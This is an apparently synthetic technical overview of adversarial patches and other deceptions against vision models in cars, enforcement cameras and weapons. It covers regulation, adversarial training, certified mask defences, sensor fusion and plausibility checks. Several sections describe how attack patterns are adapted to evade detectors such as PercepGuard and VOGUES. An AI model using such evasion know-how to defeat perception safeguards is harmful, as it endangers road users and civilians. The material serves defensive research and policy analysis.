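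### How a false detection could escalate a crisis

A false detection can do more damage in an intelligence system than in a single weapon, because leaders base larger decisions on intelligence. Suppose two hostile states watch each other by satellite, and the first state's software wrongly detects that the second's missile launchers have left their base. A third party that would gain from a war may have fooled the software, perhaps by laying out patterns on the ground. The first state puts its forces on alert as a precaution. The second state's satellites detect these real preparations, and it puts its forces on alert too. Each side now has real evidence that the other is preparing, and a correction of the original error may come too late to calm either of them.

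Danks worries more about this corruption of what decision-makers believe than about direct attacks on the decision-making software. His extreme case is nuclear weapons. Even if no government lets software decide whether to use them, software may sort the data that inform the decision. He also mentions the "flash crashes" that automated trading systems have caused in stock markets by reacting to each other. Exchanges now have rules that limit the damage, but two rival armies have no common authority to interrupt them.

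Danks argues that intelligence analysts' long experience of ordinary deception is less useful against adversarial examples, because these produce errors no human deceiver could cause. A pattern meant to fool satellites would have to be very large, as Zhang and colleagues estimated for surveillance aircraft, and a person looking at the image would probably find it strange. The danger is greatest when leaders have only minutes to decide and receive a summary instead of the image.

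In the best-known false alarm of this kind, in September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. No attacker had deceived it, and the cause was apparently sunlight reflected from clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. He had no image that settled the matter, but he drew on knowledge that the system did not use. His decision supports the idea of a human fail-safe, though it also shows how much can depend on one person's judgement.

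### Directive 3000.09 and weapons reviews

The US Department of Defense regulates autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023, which deals with deception more explicitly than most rules. Testing must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. The directive lists decoys and spoofing among possible causes of failure. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get the operator's input before continuing.

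Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every target. A commander can exercise such judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to send the weapon.

The directive sets neither a minimum success rate against adversarial patterns nor the number of patterns to test. A weapon that resists 50 known patterns could still fail against a new one. Developers must retest after changing the software, but an enemy can invent a new pattern while the software stays the same. The requirement's effectiveness therefore depends on the skill of the team that plays the enemy, which is presumably one reason for DARPA's SABER programme.

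Other countries rely mainly on legal weapons reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the protocol's members to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention software or adaptive enemies. Reviewers generally assess the weapon's normal expected use and don't have to consider every misuse. Since enemies normally try to deceive weapons, a careful reviewer should count known countermeasures as part of normal use, but no common standard requires this. Hughes warns that deep learning makes reviews harder because reviewers cannot readily tell why the software chose a target. Some states, including Australia, have publicly described their procedures, but governments rarely publish the results.

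### The UN talks in December 2026

As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. According to a UN transcript, a group of government experts adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 after three years of work. The report contains elements of a possible agreement but leaves open whether the agreement would be binding.

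The convention's review conference then met in Geneva for five days and finished early on 21 November. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether that instrument should become a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Around 100 states backed the move towards regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Any one of the three can block a protocol because the convention decides by consensus.

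The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules (ICRC, 2026). It reminded governments that 163 states had supported a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations. The committee wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects are unpredictable, and to restrict the rest. Amoroso and colleagues had already pointed out that deception complicates the ban on unpredictable weapons, because a weapon that is predictable in tests can become unpredictable once an enemy attacks its software.

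The draft calls for "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported, which leaves room for disagreement about the human fail-safe. Türkiye said that such references create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to another UN transcript. On that reading, a commander could meet the requirement without anyone looking at the picture before the weapon fires.

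GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the expert group, defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A drone with lock-on probably doesn't fit this definition, so rules based on it might cover the automatic gun at the market but not the drone that hits the house.

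## How much protection can be built into the recognition model?

Developers can train a recognition model to resist faint changes to an image, and can prove that certain patches will not change its answer. Both protections fall well short of what a car or a drone would need. The training works best against changes that people can't see, but few attackers can make such changes outside a laboratory. The proofs cover only patches up to a stated size, and the best figures are for images that show little besides the object. Many simpler defences failed as soon as an attacker took them into account.

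### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while it is learning and corrects the resulting mistakes. The aim is to keep the loss *L* low even after the worst change an attacker could make:

choose the weights that minimise the average over all images of [ the largest L( f(x + d), y ) with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every input i ]

The part in square brackets is the attacker's problem, which the computer solves by holding the weights fixed and searching for the change *d* that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. After each adjustment it has to search again, because the old changes may no longer be the ones that raise the loss most.

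Nobody can find the exact worst change to an image for a large network, so the computer approaches it in small steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took ten steps of 2/255 for every image and moved any input value that had changed by more than 8/255 back to that limit. A ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their best model also needed 300 million computer-generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to label pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels.

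### The best scores so far

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended models by their accuracy under attack. It runs a standard set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, and lowers a model's score if somebody finds a stronger attack. The first two rows below show the top entries in April 2026. The third comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), published in July, which compares 186 adversarially trained models.

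| Benchmark | Largest change per input | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object, tiny pictures) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds, tiny pictures) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds, ordinary photographs) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 model classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but none of the attacked ones. Adversarial training greatly improves on this measure. The best-known early version, from 2018, scored 44.04% under attack. Progress on the leaderboard has since slowed, and according to Bunzel its newest model dates from 2024.

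Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on such images than normally trained models of the same design. This loss has shrunk over time, since the average robust ImageNet model classified 62.6% of unaltered images correctly in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how common attacks are. The ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison got 46.7% of attacked images right on average. If an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong and all errors are equally bad, the robust model makes fewer errors only when attackers have altered more than 8.5 / (8.5 + 46.7), or about 15%, of all images. Hardly any camera on a public road is likely to face that many attacks. But some errors are worse than others, and an attacker will pick the most damaging ones, so a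 weapon's developer might accept the trade at a much lower rate of attack.

More computing power will not close the gap by itself. Bartoldson's group trained models of many sizes and extrapolated that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, even with unlimited data. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Part of the remaining gap is a fault in the benchmark. In a small test, people also scored only about 90%, because the attack had altered some of the tiny pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted.

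These benchmarks test conditions very different from those on a road or a battlefield, so the 73.71% does not estimate how often a car would correctly read an altered sign. CIFAR-10 contains aeroplanes, frogs, lorries and seven other things, one to a picture, so the model never has to find an object in a scene or follow it as the camera approaches. The limit of 8/255 is only about 3% of the brightness range, far less than a sticker changes. A developer can train against patches instead of faint changes, but the scores in the table do not measure resistance to patches.

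### Do larger models resist better?

Researchers have recently tried adversarial training on much larger models. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a new version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and supplies the image-processing part of many vision-language models. They trained it from scratch on about a billion images from the web, attacking it throughout training. Earlier groups had added a short round of adversarial training to a finished CLIP.

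| Model | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, changes up to 4/255 | ImageNet-A, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 77.5% |
| CLIP with a short round of adversarial training (best earlier result under attack) | 74.9% | 42.5% | 19.8% |
| Adversarial training from scratch | 74.8% | 60.0% | 46.1% |

The researchers conclude that the model became robust with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. That is nearly true on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong, the new model scored 31 points lower than ordinary CLIP. The two models also differ in size and training data, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference. Still, developers want vision-language models in cars mainly because they can handle unusual scenes, and the robust model seems to be worse at handling them.

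Wang's group then built a complete vision-language model on the new CLIP and gave it further adversarial training. When they attacked this model with ordinary small pixel changes, the changes formed writing in the image, although the attack wasn't designed to produce words. The most damaging changes they found thus resembled the signs that Burbano and colleagues used to give orders to a driving model. Training against small pixel changes therefore probably does little against a sign that people can also read.

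A vision-language model can also use more computing time to reason about its answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this gave little extra protection to a model with only light adversarial training. It helped more when the attacked images still resembled the model's training data, as they do if the model has had thorough adversarial training or the attack is weak.

More training data is not a reliable remedy either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. One of its tests used ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with ordinary damage such as blur, noise and fog. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million images, failed on 9.6% of these, while a small SigLIP model trained on 22 billion failed on 37.5%. The smallest DINOv2 model, trained on as many images as the largest, failed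 on 28.3%, so model size mattered a lot in this family. A model that copes with ordinary damage may still fail against a pattern designed to fool it.

### A proof for small changes

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because someone may always find a stronger attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. Yan and Yin describe randomised smoothing, the best-known general method. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

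Let *s* be the noise level (the standard deviation of the noise added to each input), *pA* the share of noisy copies that receive the most common label, and *pB* the share that receive the runner-up. Let *z* be the inverse normal function, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.9) = 1.28. The label cannot change as long as the size of the attacker's change is below:

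R = (s/2) × ( z(pA) − z(pB) )

Here "size" means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change of size *D* moves every noisy copy by *D*, which lowers *z*(*pA*) by at most *D*/*s* and raises *z*(*pB*) by at most *D*/*s*. The leading label stays ahead if *z*(*pA*) − *D*/*s* is greater than *z*(*pB*) + *D*/*s*. Solving this for *D* gives the formula for *R*.

Suppose inputs range from 0 to 1, *s* is 0.5, *pA* is 0.9 and *pB* is 0.1. Then *R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. A patch that covers 1% of a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 502 pixels, and so 1,505 inputs. If the patch changes each input by 0.5, the total change has size √(1,505 × 0.25), or about 19.4. This is about 30 times *R*, so the certificate does not cover the patch.

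Stronger noise would not solve this problem. To reach 19.4 with the same shares, *s* would have to be about 15, which is 15 times the range from black to white, and no model could recognise anything in such an image. The certificate doesn't even cover an invisible change of 1/255 to all 150,528 inputs, which has a size of 1.5.

A patch outside the certificate may still fail to fool the model, because the proof has to allow for the worst model that fits the measured shares. Yan and Yin report a second theorem showing that, for any change larger than *R*, some model fits those shares and would give a different answer. Extending the guarantee therefore requires more information about the model or the attack.

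### Proofs made for patches

In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels inside the patch without limit but leaves the rest of the image alone. Some certified defences, such as the leading example PatchCleanser (2022), exploit this by covering parts of the image. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on German road signs, using 36 square masks in an overlapping grid. The masks are large enough that at least one of them completely hides the patch, wherever the attacker puts it.

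The software first classifies the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, for each mask that gave a minority answer, it classifies the image again with every possible second mask added. It returns a minority answer only if that answer stays the same every time, and otherwise returns the majority answer.

To certify an image, a tester takes the version without a patch and classifies it under each mask alone and under every pair of masks, which makes 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 classifications. If all 666 are correct, no patch of the stated size can change the final answer. One mask hides the patch, and the masked image is the same as it would be without an attack. The correct label therefore appears in the first round, and no second mask can change it. A wrong label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides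 the patch and restores the correct label.

With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified almost none of the signs. Each mask covers about 9% of the image, although the patch covers only 2.4%, and a mask over the middle of a speed limit sign can hide the digits. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the model on signs with pairs of masks over them. The table shows the results for the larger of their two models.

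| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered signs, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Unaltered signs, with PatchCleanser | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Signs with a test patch, no defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Signs with a test patch, with PatchCleanser | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Certified against any patch of that size | 4.8% | 60.0% |

The researchers designed the test patches against the undefended model, so an attacker who knew about the masks might do more damage. The test patches reduced accuracy on these signs to 85.7%, and even an attacker who knew about the masks could not reduce it below 60.0%, so the worst case lies between those two figures.

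The guarantee covers a single square patch, about 12 cm across on a 75 cm wide sign that fills the image. It doesn't cover the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, which used several stickers. The tests were also digital, on 2,000 images already cropped to the sign.

On ImageNet, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, report much higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser with the same type of model:

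| Patch size | CertMask | PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the image | 77.6% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 74.0% | 59.0% |

CertMask uses a single round of masking, with masks arranged so that exactly six of them hide the patch wherever it lies. If the model's answers disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the software returns that label. This rule seems to leave a gap, because an attacker could look for a patch that makes the model give the same wrong label on exactly six of the images where the patch still shows, without changing its answers on the rest. The software would then return the wrong label. Such a patch might be hard to make, but a proof has to rule it out. Unless CertMask has a further safeguard, the PatchCleanser figures are safer to rely on.

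Lyu and colleagues also present their method as much faster, because the computation grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. But it needs many more masks. By their formula, the setting they used against the 3% patch takes 1,080 masks for a 224-by-224-pixel image, whereas PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs at most 666 classifications.

Running time matters most in a moving car. If one classification takes a millisecond (an illustrative figure), 666 of them run one after another take two-thirds of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 9 metres. If the first 36 answers agree, the computer can stop there, after the car has travelled only half a metre. Extra hardware can run many classifications at once. An enforcement camera could take longer, since the fine goes out days later, but masks are badly suited to number plates because a mask over one character removes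 information that appears nowhere else on the plate.

All these certified figures are for classifiers. Certifying a detector is harder because it can report any number of objects in any position. To resist hiding attacks, the software could accept every object it finds under at least one mask. But then a mistake under any one mask would add an object that isn't there, which would make appearing attacks easier. Small objects, such as distant pedestrians, are the hardest to certify because a mask can cover them completely. High certified accuracy for cropped signs therefore does not apply to the detector that has to find them in the street.

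A car also cannot determine whether the sign in front of it belongs to the certified 60%, because it lacks the correct label and the patch-free image that the tester had. *MRCert* (2026), published in October, claims to be the first masking method that can certify already-patched images after deployment. If that claim holds up, certificates would be considerably more useful on the road.

### Cleaning the image and detecting patches

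Software can also try to remove the attacker's pattern before the model receives the image. Compressing or blurring the image discards fine detail. Diffusion-based purification tries to restore the scene without the pattern by adding random noise and then removing it with an image generator.

Cleaning the image works best against faint patterns. Mild blurring may have little effect on a printed patch, because its designer has usually optimised it over many simulated views. The designer can also include the cleaning step in the simulation. Stronger cleaning removes more of the patch but also more of the sign, and an image generator that fills in the missing parts could in principle add a digit that was not on the sign.

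Another approach is to find the patch and cover it. Bunzel has worked on a detector that searches for regions of high entropy, meaning unusually irregular detail. Many adversarial patches have such detail, but so do foliage and real graffiti. The strip of tape that made a Tesla misread a speed limit had no dense pattern, and the false road signs by Ma and colleagues look like street art or advertising. An attacker who knows what the detector looks for can also design the patch to be smoother.

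Masks offer a more reliable way to detect a patch. The software can raise an alarm whenever the 36 single-mask answers differ, without working out the correct label. If all 36 answers would be correct without an attack, the answer with the patch hidden will still be correct during one. The other answers then either match it or differ and trigger the alarm. This guarantee needs only 36 classifications and no pairs of masks, so it should cover more images than a guarantee of the correct label.

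An alarm suits an enforcement camera, because a person can then read the plate. It helps a car less, because the car still has no reliable reading of the speed limit. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can also set off the alarm on purpose. Even without an attack, if the software wrongly flags one sign in 1,000 and a car passes 200 signs a day, the driver gets a false alarm about every five days.

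### Why so many defences failed

A defence can resist the usual attacks just because it disrupts the attacker's search. Suppose the software rounds each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before recognition. A very small change to a pixel then usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. The defence appears perfect, but harmful changes still exist. The attacker can find them by ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient, then testing the result on the real system.

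This problem, called gradient masking, has misled many researchers. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that the AutoAttack team retested more than 50 defended models and found that most of the original results were too high by over 10 percentage points. Four published defences on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard score between 0% and 1.35% under attack, hardly better than no defence.

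Adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, can reveal weaknesses that even AutoAttack misses. Several defences listed on RobustBench add a component to a model that has already had adversarial training. In the three cases below, the component seemed to help until somebody designed an attack for it.

| Added component | Accuracy under attack without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, after a tailored attack |
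|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top CIFAR-10 model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on an older model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all three cases, the addition left the model slightly worse than before. The neural ODE block failed against a fairly simple attack that designed the changes on the original model and then used them on the defended one. The best ImageNet score in Bunzel's comparison, 62.12%, also comes from a model with MeanSparse and was measured only with AutoAttack, so it may be a few points too high.

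A sound adaptive test has to target the complete system, including any cleaning, masks or alarms. If part of the system blocks the gradient, the tester needs a substitute for that part. If the defence is random, the tester has to average over many runs, or the attack may only work against one random outcome. The tester should also try attacks that need no gradient and attacks that transfer from an undefended model, and count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. RobustBench normally leaves out defences that rely on randomness or run an optimisation for every image, unless they come with a proof, because these often make gradient attacks harder without adding much real robustness.

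Simple checks can expose a weak test of a defence. Giving an attack more steps should never make it less successful, and an attacker who may change every pixel without limit should succeed almost every time. If he doesn't, the attack is faulty and the defence may not work. Passing these checks doesn't prove that a defence is safe, because better attacks have broken some defences even after their inventors ran adaptive tests.

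For a car or a drone, the tester would also have to print new patterns designed to fool the defended product and try them from many distances and in different light. The photographs of printed patches from DARPA's GARD programme can't replace this step, because those patches predate any new defence and so weren't designed to defeat it.

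## Can other sensors and plausibility checks catch what the model misses?

Other sensors and plausibility checks can catch some deceptions, such as an obstacle that isn't there or a car that is suddenly classified as a pedestrian. They are much weaker against altered signs, because only the camera can read a sign. Researchers have also deceived several sensors with a single object, and one well-known check raised almost no alarms against a pattern adapted to evade it. Responding to an alarm can also be risky, because an attacker may want the car to stop or the weapon to break off its attack.

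### What the other sensors measure

Sensor fusion combines cameras with other sensors, such as radar and lidar, into one estimate of the scene.

| Sensor | What it measures well | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, writing and fine detail | Exact distance, unless a second camera helps |
| Lidar | Distance and three-dimensional shape, by day and night | What a sign says, or the colour of a traffic light |
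| Radar | Distance and speed, even in fog and rain | Writing, colour or fine shape |

When Nassi and colleagues projected an image of a person onto the road, a lidar would have measured only flat road there, and the mismatch could have exposed the projection. A poster of a stop sign is harder to expose, because a real sign is also a flat board. The tape that made a Tesla read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph changed nothing that lidar or radar can measure. Combining sensors therefore helps to establish whether an object exists and where it is, but hardly helps to establish what a sign means.

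Sensors also disagree when nobody is attacking them. If an oncoming car is closing at 30 metres per second and the lidar data are a tenth of a second older than the camera image, the car's position will differ by 3 metres between the two sensors. The software has to tolerate such differences, so an attacker who shifts an object by less than the tolerance does not trigger an alarm.

### When one object deceives two sensors

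Suppose an attack deceives the camera 10% of the time and the lidar 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together 0.1 × 0.1, or 1% of the time. More generally, if *p* is the chance of deceiving the camera and *c* is the chance that the lidar fails whenever the camera does:

chance that both fail = p × c

If the sensors fail independently, *c* is 0.1. If the same object deceives both, *c* can approach 1, and the chance that both fail rises towards 10%.

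The result also depends on how the software combines the sensors. In one common design, which *SoK* calls late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software matches a lidar box with a camera box if they overlap enough. The developer has to decide what happens to a box without a match. With independent failures, an attack would succeed this often:

| Rule | Hiding a real obstacle | Inventing an obstacle |
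|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 1% | 19% |
| Brake only if both sensors report it | 19% | 1% |

The 19% is 1 − 0.9², the chance that the attack deceives at least one sensor. So a second sensor makes one kind of attack much harder and the other easier. If both sensors always fail together, all four figures become 10%, and the second sensor gives no protection.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) shows that the two sensors can fail together. The researchers designed a 3D-printed object that a self-driving system would fail to detect and then hit. They altered the object's shape because shape affects both the camera image and the lidar's distance measurements. They tested the attack on the fusion software of open-source driving systems, using real driving scenarios, and confirmed with real sensors that the printed object worked. The objects mentioned earlier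 also hide a vehicle from lidar, camera and radar at the same time.

### When one sensor is enough

Many newer systems feed the data from all sensors into one neural network, which learns how much weight to give each sensor. An attacker may then need to deceive only the sensor with the most weight. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that combine camera and radar, using recorded driving data and disturbing one sensor at a time. The table shows the results for four of the eleven disturbances, each at its strongest setting.

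| Disturbance | Change in detection score (two models) | Change in average depth error (three models) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image blurred vertically | −25% for both | +116% to +412% |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | −4% and −8% | +13% to +21% |
| False radar points added (50%) | −2% and −7% | +1% to +2% |
| Radar points removed (70%) | −3% for both | +2% to +4% |

The 25% fall probably understates the damage from blur, because Zhou and colleagues altered the images from only the front camera, one of six on each car. Both detection scores stopped falling at about the same point under several kinds of strong blur, as one would expect if the front view had become useless while the other five still worked.

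The radar attacks did little harm because the models rely mainly on the camera. The detection models typically look for objects in the image and then keep only the radar points that match one. This filters out false radar points, but if the camera misses a pedestrian, a correct radar echo probably can't make up for it. The experiment used blur and lens distortion instead of printed patches, so it measures how much these models depend on the camera but not how often a patch would cause errors.

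*Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) used a patch to attack models that combine camera and lidar data. A patch on a vehicle could make such a model miss the vehicle, even though lidar supplies most of the model's information about distance and shape and the attack left the lidar data unchanged.

Researchers often recommend sensor fusion without checking whether it would stop the attack they describe. *SoK* found that 16 of 48 studies proposed a multi-sensor defence, many without evidence that it would work.

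### Does it move like a person?

A system can also check whether an object behaves as its label implies. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, introduces PercepGuard, a check that uses only the detector's boxes over time, not the picture. A neural network learns how the boxes of cars, pedestrians and other road users typically move and change shape, then predicts a label from them. The system raises an alarm if this label differs from the detector's.

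Suppose a car follows another at 50 km/h, and a patch makes the detector label the car in front as a pedestrian. The box stays the same size, which would mean the pedestrian is also moving at 50 km/h. If a real pedestrian were standing 40 metres ahead, the box would double in size in about 1.4 seconds. A plausibility check needs the rear car's speed to detect the error, because a box of constant size could also belong to a pedestrian seen from a parked car.

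In tests on recorded driving data, PercepGuard raised false alarms for at most 5% of ordinary objects and caught up to 99% of patch attacks. The detection rate fell to 85.6% when attackers who knew about the check also changed the shape of the boxes. When Man and colleagues added the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object to the check, the rate rose to 99% on simulated data. In physical tests with a screen or projector on a moving vehicle, the check caught 43 of 45 attacks.

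Other researchers got weaker results. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a rival defence, tested PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which an attack made cars register as pedestrians. It measured an F1 score of 0.781, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Catching 99% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate would give about 0.97 if half the sequences were attacks. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the check flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. That attack kept the label the same and moved the boxes only slightly, so that the car would predict the wrong path for another vehicle.

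VOGUES, by Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), instead uses a separate model to look for a person's head, torso and limbs, or a car's roof and wheels. If an attack has moved the tracker's box to one side, the model finds these parts outside the box and none inside it. The developers reported that VOGUES detected 96.78% of attacks on average, with 3.29% false alarms. It can't detect invented objects, because a realistic picture of a person also has a head and limbs.

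Some checks compare images from several cameras or use a language model to judge whether the scene makes sense. *AD²* (2026) compares overlapping camera views as well as successive frames. This should make tampering with one camera's image easier to detect than a printed sign, which appears in the right place in every view. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes a case in which an attack relabelled the vehicle ahead as a stop sign. Ordinary software would have stopped the car, but a language model detected that the label had changed after three normal frames, and the car kept its speed.

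An attack that works from the first frame produces no such change. The sign memory in some production cars has the same limit, since it helps only if the car has already read the sign correctly. A speed limit sign with tape on it produces the same false reading throughout the approach, and it stands as still as any other sign.

### The checks against the umbrella

Xie and colleagues tested three checks against the umbrella pattern that draws a drone towards its target, and designed new versions of the pattern to evade the checks. The version used against PercepGuard gave the shrunken bounding box the proportions of a person. The version used against VOGUES also had to fool the models that detect people and their body parts, which it did by imitating the pose the person had held just before opening the umbrella.

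| How often the check raised an alarm | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with an ordinary umbrella | not reported | 66.3% |
| Original pattern | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Pattern adapted to the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

These are averages over four trackers. The adapted pattern nearly always evaded PercepGuard, but the test used only the boxes. Man and colleagues had found that speed data made evasion much harder, and a drone has data on its own speed. But an attacker could still make the box shrink slowly. If the box around a person 12 metres away halves in height within one second, the person appears to have run 12 metres in that time, about as fast as the best sprinters. If the box takes five seconds to halve, the person appears to be jogging.

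VOGUES still raised an alarm for the adapted pattern about half the time, but on average it raised alarms more often for the ordinary umbrella, presumably because the umbrella hides most of the body. If both were equally common, an alarm would therefore be slightly more likely to mean a harmless umbrella than an adapted attack. The alarm rate for the adapted pattern ranged from 32.4% to 77.9% depending on the tracker. Xie and colleagues also had to retrain part of VOGUES because its developers had not released that part.

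Adapting the pattern to evade the checks made the attack only slightly less successful. Against the most vulnerable tracker, the pattern's success score fell from 78.7% to 76.8% when adapted to PercepGuard and to 69.4% when adapted to VOGUES.

The third check, *VisionGuard* (2024), monitors the vehicle's own movement, assuming that a deceived vehicle will brake or turn abruptly. Its developers had tested it against nine attacks, in simulation and physically. The umbrella pattern evaded it at every alarm threshold tested, even those at which ordinary tracking triggered an alarm. But the umbrella test was a simulation of only one attacked flight and one ordinary flight, each about 130 frames long, which is too little data to estimate an alarm rate.

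All three tests assumed that the attacker knew the tracker, and the adapted patterns were not tested on commercial drones. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two light drones they crashed lacked tracking checks that the larger DJI Mini 4 Pro has. Those checks may have helped keep the Mini out of the umbrella's reach, but it also started much further away.

### Missed attacks or false alarms

A developer can make a check less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more attacks. If PercepGuard raises a false alarm for 5% of ordinary objects, a car that passes 300 road users on a trip gets about 15 false alarms. Suppose the car reacts only after three alarms in a row for the same object. If the alarms are independent, false alarms fall to 300 × 0.05³, or about 0.04 per trip. But the chance of catching an adaptive attack falls from 85.6% to 0.856³, or 63%, and the car needs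 more time to react.

The alarms are unlikely to be independent, because an umbrella that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. Repeating the check therefore removes fewer false alarms than the calculation suggests, though it may also miss fewer real attacks.

False alarms are easier to accept if the car reacts mildly. With the delay and braking used in the earlier example, a car needs 20.7 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 14.4 metres from 40 km/h. Driving 200 metres at the lower speed takes 3.6 seconds longer. Doing this for each of 15 false alarms would add less than a minute to a trip, whereas 15 emergency stops would make the car unusable and dangerous.

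### Stored maps

A car can check signs against a stored map, but not against lidar or radar data. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop even if a patch hides the sign. If the map gives a limit of 35 mph, the car can reject a reading of 85. The car can also use lane markings on the map to detect a false line of stickers that leads into oncoming traffic.

But the map may be out of date or missing a temporary limit at roadworks. If the car always follows the map, it will ignore a genuine new sign. If it always obeys the lower of the two limits, tape can't make it speed up, but a false 5 km/h sign can still make it slow down. A map also doesn't show whether a traffic light is red or a pedestrian is crossing.

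The car also has to know where it is. Self-driving systems often calculate their position to within centimetres by combining satellite navigation with motion sensors, according to *SoK*. A car 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side in a 3.5-metre lane, so a larger sideways error could take it over the line if it steered by the map. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) describes attacks on positioning that combines several sensors, both on straight roads and in turns. A map check is therefore strongest when the attacker can alter a sign but can't also interfere with the car's positioning.

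### Slowing, stopping and handing over

When the evidence conflicts, a car can slow down, stop or ask a driver to take over. At 110 km/h, the car travels 153 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to understand the situation, so it has to keep driving safely until she is ready. A robotaxi has no driver and may have to stop by itself.

An attacker can exploit this fallback just by making the car's sensors disagree. A car that stops in its lane can be hit from behind and can block other traffic. Suppose 2,500 cars an hour use two lanes, and one lane can carry 1,800. If a robotaxi blocks the other lane, the queue grows by 700 cars an hour, or about 117 in ten minutes. Slowing down and pulling over is safer than stopping in the lane, but the car must then find a clear space using sensors that may be unreliable.

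Uncertain results are easier to handle with traffic cameras, because a record can wait for human review. If a camera records 10,000 vehicles a day and flags 1% of them, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each picture will finish in 50 minutes. A few attackers who trigger the check on purpose would add little work. A live police alert allows much less time for review.

Plate readers can also use evidence from outside the image. If a road sensor counts 1,000 vehicles and the software records only 950 plates, the operator knows some are missing. If two cameras 100 kilometres apart record the same number within 20 minutes, the car would have had to drive at least 300 km/h, so one record is probably false or one plate is a copy. The comparison between cameras works only if one of them records the car the number belongs to at about the same time.

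| | Car | Traffic camera | Weapon with lock-on |
|---|---|---|---|
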